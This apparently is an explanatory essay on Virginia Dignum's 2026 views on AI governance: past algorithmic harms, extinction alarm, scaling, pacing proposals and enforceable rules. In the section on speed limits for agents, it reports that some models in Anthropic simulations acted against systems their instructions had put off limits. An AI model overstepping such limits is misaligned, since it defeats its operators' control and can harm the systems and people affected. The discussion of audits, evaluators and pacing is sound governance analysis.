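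The British Post Office relied on Horizon, an accounting system that showed shortfalls in branches where no money was missing. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 sub-postmasters, who ran the branches, were convicted based on its figures, about 700 of them in cases the Post Office itself prosecuted. In 2025 the public inquiry found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result. Dignum writes that no one was willing to question the software's output, but the sub-postmasters questioned it for years. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone gave them reason to doubt it, and the accused had no access to the records that might have provided that reason.

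None of the three involved generative AI. One program scored applications, Robodebt divided annual income by 26, and Horizon added up takings. They had very little intelligence, but they caused great harm because organisations treated their output as fact and left the people affected to disprove it. An agency could easily use a language model the same way, for instance to read claims and draft refusals. Some mistakes would then be harder to prove. Anyone could show Robodebt's error with simple arithmetic, while a model's mistake may be different each time and come with a fluent explanation. But a capable model might also notice that a claimant had no job in March, though we can't tell from these three cases how often it would.

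These recorded harms give Dignum the reference class that she finds missing for extinction. But a rule that puts recorded harms first will always favour familiar dangers over new ones. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), a writer who thinks extinction or complete loss of human power is more likely than not argues for the opposite rule. The writer says all other work on resilience is "meaningless if humanity goes extinct" and calls for an international ban on more powerful systems. That reasoning goes too far, because it would also have delayed repaying the Australian debts until the world was safe from asteroids. A government can address both present harms and extinction risk, unless they compete for the same money or attention.

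### Does the alarm crowd out other harms?

Dignum argues that speculation about superintelligence draws attention away from bias, opacity, job losses and environmental damage. She makes this case in *Fear, Futures, Responsibility* (2026), which she wrote after an interview with the historian Yuval Harari at Davos angered her. In her view, the speculation also helps powerful companies by creating a sense of urgency that justifies rapid deployment and weaker regulation. She would rather discuss who controls the data, the computing power and the means of deploying AI, and she considers coordination, not superintelligence, the central challenge.

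The events of September only partly fit this. Franzen cites a poll of roughly 2,300 responses by Blue Rose Research, a firm aligned with the US Democrats, in which 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would one day endanger the human species and 80% expected heavy job losses within a decade. Critics have accused the firm of asking leading questions about AI, so the exact figures deserve little trust. Still, fear of extinction had evidently not stopped people from worrying about jobs. The alarm also did not always help those who want less regulation. Some of the most worried people were demanding a ban, while Donald Trump and his administration dismissed the fears.

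She is calmer about work than the people polled. She told The Paper that machines have replaced labour throughout industrial history, on farms and in offices, and that each change hurt some people, so societies need safety nets for the transition. But farms and offices still need people, and she expects firms that rush to replace their staff to create problems for themselves. The 80% figure measures what people expect, not whether jobs are disappearing. Her historical argument is not conclusive either, because earlier machines left people the tasks that needed judgement and language, and today's models can do some of those too.

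### Tulips and the belief in scale

In *Is AI the new Tulip Mania?* (2026), Dignum compares investment in AI with the Dutch trade in rare tulip bulbs, whose prices collapsed in 1637. Tulip buyers mistook rarity for value, and rising prices seemed to prove them right. AI differs because it has real uses, such as in drug discovery and logistics. She describes the idea that the largest model will win and that scale amounts to intelligence as a belief system. She accepts that making models bigger can improve them, but says investors have come to treat size itself as the breakthrough.

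She was blunter with The Paper in August, saying that any field that concentrates on scaling up eventually becomes a pyramid scheme in which those at the top gain and everyone else bears the consequences. She would prefer a toolbox with many different tools to a single screwdriver that keeps getting bigger. She also objects that endless growth would exceed what the planet can support. The essay on tulips mentions "escalating environmental demands" but gives no figure for energy or water, so readers cannot tell how close she thinks that limit is.

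Those who invest in scale also have evidence for their view. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Bregman finds METR's graph of AI's abilities scarier than the famous graph of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, because its line climbs far more steeply. METR's graph does not separate the effects of larger models and better methods, so it is compatible with Dignum's toolbox. But the progress it shows is hard to reconcile with a pyramid scheme, which produces nothing.

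Her best evidence is about the whole economy. She argues that if scale were transforming it, productivity should be accelerating, but national statistics show no clear rise in GDP per hour worked due to AI. She lists possible explanations, including slow adoption and poor measurement. We should expect only a small effect this early anyway. If AI made a tenth of all working hours 10% more productive over three years, output per hour would rise by about 1%, or a third of a per cent a year, which ordinary fluctuations can easily hide.

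Uppsala University's *Is AI a bubble that might burst?* (2026) reported in January that the big AI companies accounted for most of a roughly 10% rise on the main US exchanges. Many observers thought the companies' large profits could justify the rise, unlike the weak earnings of internet companies in 2000, but even more doubted that it would last. Those profits do distinguish AI from tulip mania, though they depend partly on AI companies buying chips and computing power from one another's suppliers in the expectation of future growth, and any judgement about share prices soon goes out of date. Dignum fears that even a successful boom would leave most of the power with a few companies and lead schools to teach prompting instead of critical thinking.

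### Who gets to choose

The same worry explains her response to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who published a 6,500-word open letter in August promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone. According to The Paper, she regarded the letter as self-interested marketing in which he took the present course of AI and the need for more data centres for granted. She said that his resistance to regulation suits Meta's business and that his support for open models is a strategy against OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if she is right, open models may still spread power more widely than closed ones.

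At a meeting on AI and democracy in Copenhagen in April, she connected corporate power with how people deal with institutions. In *AI and Democracy* (2026) she complains that we have built a digital society without asking whether we wanted one "without human contact points". She wants to tax those who extract value from AI, but she doubts that regulation can fully control the largest technology companies, so she thinks Europe needs its own alternatives. She also asks users to stop relying on a single platform and wants to build demand for other services across Europe.

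It is less clear what those alternatives should look like. In 2023 she signed a call for public money to build European models at least as large as the best American ones, but in 2026 she describes the pursuit of size as a dangerous bet. A European model of that size would move some power from California to Europe, but it would need the same chips and a great deal of electricity. The smaller, specialised models she now prefers would cost less, but they may not match the largest ones at everything.

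## What rules does she want for companies, governments and authors?

In Thinking in Public in September 2026, Dignum compared AI with a car that can reach 300 km/h but must keep to 30 outside a school. She was arguing that people can give a technology direction without holding back its progress. A speed limit restricts the driver in a particular place but leaves the manufacturer free to build a faster engine. Most of her proposals for AI likewise restrict what companies and governments do with a system, and she says much less about how capable the system may become.

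### Speed limits for AI agents

A 30 km/h speed limit works because a sign shows the limit, a camera measures the car's speed, and the police can use the number plate to identify the owner, who has to pay the fine. Similarly, a company running an AI agent would write down which systems the agent may enter and how much it may spend, log the agent's actions, and identify itself as responsible for them. A regulator could then fine the company for a breach.

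Dignum mentions a series of workshops on autonomous agents and norms, which her husband started in 1996, as an example of earlier research on such limits. Researchers in that field distinguish regimentation, which makes a violation impossible, from enforcement, which punishes it afterwards. For example, a bank uses regimentation if it blocks a customer's card when the balance reaches zero, and enforcement if it lets the customer overspend and then charges a fee.

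Regimentation is safer, but unlike enforcement it leaves no room for exceptions, such as an expectant father speeding to the hospital. Enforcement deters only those who mind paying the charge. Software has no money to lose, so the company has to pay, which fits Dignum's view that the company should be responsible. In simulations that Anthropic ran after its security incidents, some models acted against systems that their instructions had put off limits. This is a reason to use both methods, and for the most harmful actions a company would do better to withhold the password than to forbid its use.

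She also wants people to decide openly what a system is for. In her essay *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), she criticised Yoshua Bengio for saying at a large meeting in New Delhi that AI systems should make predictions "without any goal", because goals introduce bias. She relied on attendees' recordings for the remark. She replied that if nobody sets a goal, the developers' design choices and incentives will set one by default. She is right that somebody still chooses what a system predicts, and for whom. But her own reading of the Midas story gives a reason to favour Bengio's idea, since a system that only predicts has no goal to pursue too far.

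### From pledges to binding rules

About 300,000 people attended the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Dignum welcomed the crowd but thought that it had little influence, because governments and chief executives made the decisions in closed sessions. She listed four things that would count as real impact:

- governance frameworks "with teeth" in place of voluntary pledges
- protection of data sovereignty, so that outsiders cannot simply extract a country's data
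- public money for independent research, and not only for adopting products from elsewhere
- labour strategies that governments, workers and communities design together

She names no statute, agency or penalty for any of the four. The EU's AI Act is one example of how such rules could be enforced. Breaking a voluntary pledge carries no fine, but under the Act regulators can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover for prohibited uses of AI. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be €7 billion.

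Three months later she went further in *On Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), her review of Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, or formal teaching letter, which deals with AI. She complained that he had skipped question zero. She had put that question to an organisation about to use AI in 2022, but now she put it to society as a whole, asking whether anyone should build certain systems at all and, if so, who should do it, how fast and "with what democratic mandate". She wrote that "no" is a legitimate answer and that governments may impose moratoriums and prohibitions in specific domains.

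Dignum would let a government ban particular uses of AI, whatever the model's level of ability. This is compatible with her opposition to the 2023 pause, which the Future of Life Institute wanted to apply to every model above a certain level of ability, regardless of use. But she does not list the domains a ban would cover or say who should choose them, which makes her proposal hard to judge.

Dignum calls the spread of machines that kill without human judgement one of the most urgent and least regulated problems of AI governance. But she objects to treating military AI as a special category, because she sees no categorical difference between an algorithm-guided missile and other weapons that states regulate just as badly. She says every weapons system needs effective human control and political accountability.

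Singling out a technology can still serve that rule. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when someone steps on them, without anyone deciding at that moment to kill that person. A ban on weapons that select their own human targets would have the same justification.

Dignum is hardest on governments. She writes that most of them lack the expertise, the money and above all the political will to challenge the largest technology companies, and that they fear falling behind in a race. Regulation in these conditions may give only the appearance of control. She concludes that governments "urgently need to shake off their passivity". This leaves a gap in her argument, because she is asking for courage from governments she has just described as dependent. Public money for independent research would fill part of the gap, since a ministry with its own experts would not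 have to rely on a company's account of its product.

Pope Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 encyclical on the condition of workers, influenced labour law through the organisations and movements it inspired. Dignum thinks the new encyclical will need similar support from bishops, Catholic universities and development organisations.

She mostly sets tasks for others on the information environment. She faults the Pope for giving no guidance on how to regulate the algorithms that amplify content, fund independent public media, govern synthetic content or teach digital literacy on a large scale. These questions are well chosen, but her essay doesn't answer them either.

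### Proposals from the bodies she joined

Dignum's committees have produced more detailed plans than she has, but she shouldn't be credited with all of them. The UN advisory body made seven recommendations in its final report in September 2024, including the scientific panel that now exists, a regular policy dialogue between governments, and a global fund to help poorer countries get access to AI. The body's members came from governments, companies and universities, so the report is evidence of what she could accept in a compromise. Although she is a former UN adviser, in the encyclical essay she says she thinks the UN is too fragile to exercise effective authority over transnational companies.

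The European expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines were also joint work, and they were not binding. The ACM published principles on generative AI in 2023, but they are not evidence of Dignum's views, because the terms it lists for her as chair and co-chair of its policy council begin in 2024.

### Pacing and direction

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the automation of AI research. They wrote that their employers believed they might be close to automating it, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capabilities so that safety work and oversight can keep up. They wanted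 to be able to slow down if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The number of signatories rose from 1,171 to 1,324, the figure the programmer Simon Willison cites on his blog.

The signatories asked a government for help because AI laboratories face what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. In the table, two laboratories, A and B, each choose between slowing down and racing. The first number in each cell is A's gain and the second is B's; all the numbers are invented.

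| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Now let a regulator catch a racing laboratory with probability q and fine it an amount f. Racing then costs qf on average, and slowing down becomes the better choice in both cases if

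qf > 1.

A voluntary pledge fails this test because f is zero. The same reasoning supports Dignum's demand for enforceable rules, so she and the signatories have more in common than their dispute over pacing suggests.

On 31 July Dignum discussed the statement in *Pacing is not direction*, a post in *Thinking in Public*. Her essay on the encyclical, from two months earlier, helps explain the distinction. Its question zero covered whether to build a system, who should build it, with what mandate and at what pace. The employees' request concerns only pace. A company could respect every limit on how fast its models improve and still sell a town council a program that wrongly refuses people housing benefit. Such limits would not have stopped Robodebt either, because its calculation only required dividing by 26.

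In the same essay she also objected that the panel presenting the encyclical included a co-founder of Anthropic but nobody from civil society or the communities that AI harms. By that standard the employees' statement has a similar defect, since everyone who signed it works for an AI company and they addressed it to one government. Some of them shared her concern, though. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote beside her signature that a race without assurances that the technology serves the public interest leaves no room for being intentional about it. Keeping the request narrow also had a practical advantage, because more than a thousand employees of rival companies could agree that the world may need a way to slow AI development, but they would probably not have agreed on what direction it should take.

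The best reply to Dignum is that oversight takes time to build. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Legislators were still negotiating it when ChatGPT appeared, so they had to add rules for general-purpose models, and the Act came into force only in August 2024. If a country needs three years to pass a law and train inspectors, and AI's abilities double every six months, those abilities will have grown 64-fold by the time the inspectors start work. If they double once a year, they will have grown eightfold. These growth rates are invented, but anyone who wants independent inspectors has a reason to prefer the slower one.

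Amodei made this case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that the 2023 pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He argued that today's models provide a lot of evidence, and that an extra year or two of work on them before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He added that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and that pacing would give it more time to deliberate.

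Others have been more specific about how to use the time. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an August post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, lists several uses, including independent auditors with plenty of practice, outside investigations of individual incidents and work on governance. Much of that list is in line with Dignum's views. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, an earlier post on the same blog, argues that companies and governments have to prepare such cooperation in advance because they may be unable to arrange it once they need it.

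Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Then companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise prevent this. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In the table, the evaluators raise q, the chance of catching a company that breaks its word, but only a government can set f.

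Amodei borrows embedded evaluators from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. Dignum would have reason to be wary of that model, because she thinks AI companies systematically try to shape the rules in their own favour. Large American banks also had supervisors working inside them before the 2008 crash. Whether evaluators are independent depends on who pays them and who can dismiss them.

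By the end of November, Amodei had also proposed a speed limit. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles for legislation from Amodei's second essay: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds ever better AI without people), and pacing. Dignum's limit is like one on drivers outside a school, whereas Amodei's is like one on how quickly manufacturers bring out faster cars. A country could have both, and the audits would help to enforce either.

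Some people think Amodei's limit is far too generous. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because that is much longer than America's lead over China, he says the two countries would have to agree to slow down. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while they negotiate. Amodei thinks a stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

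Dignum rejects the idea that AI development is inevitable and calls it a political choice. The table partly supports her view, because a rule can change what the laboratories do, but it also shows why no laboratory or country can easily make that choice alone. Pacing would give governments time to write the rules she wants, though they could waste that time.

### Research and writing

Dignum applies similar reasoning to her own profession. In *When Speed Becomes the Enemy of Knowledge* (March 2026), she responded to a *Science* article by Ariel Rosenfeld, a researcher she knows well, about why he might "hire" AI instead of a graduate student. He wrote that students are invaluable in the long run, but their value emerges slowly, while AI delivers immediately. Dignum agreed with him about the pressure but thought he was deeply wrong about where it leads.

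Dignum blames the way universities and funders judge academics. Counting publications, citations and grant deliverables rewards output and penalises the slow work of training someone. A supervisor with a three-year grant may wait two years for a new student to produce anything useful, while a model can draft a passable literature review in minutes. But writing the review is only a means for the student to acquire judgement, along with arguing with the supervisor and revising assumptions after a failed experiment. Dignum fears a generation that knows how to use AI and not much else.

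She proposes that universities and funders explicitly value mentorship when they assess research, and that funders give grants that last long enough for people to develop. She also wants universities to ask whether they exist to produce publications or to educate thinkers. She doesn't ask individual researchers to hold out alone, because doing so would damage their careers and their students' prospects. Laboratories face the same dilemma on a larger scale, and the solution in both cases is to change the rules for everyone.

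She also expects a well-trained mind to eventually produce something "no model could anticipate", but the case for training students doesn't depend on that prediction. Someone has to decide which questions deserve an answer and judge the answers, and only today's students can take over that work when their supervisors retire. A laboratory that replaces its students saves money now but relies on other laboratories to train its future staff.

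Dignum discussed authors' use of AI in August in *Between Spell check and fabrication*. The Scientific Advice Mechanism, which gives the European Commission independent scientific advice, had published guidelines on its own use of AI. Dignum thought them relevant because an advisory body was proposing to apply to itself the kind of standards it recommends to others, which she called "rarer than it should be". In the September post, she also asks journalists to stop writing that AI "is taking control", and to report percentages for the risk of human extinction as personal opinions.

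### The complaint about *The AI Paradox*

Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed a complaint against Dignum over her book *The AI Paradox*, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026). The complaint concerned allegations that the book contained references invented by an AI system and other signs of AI use. Dignum denied that any references were fabricated and said she had made "ordinary editing mistakes".
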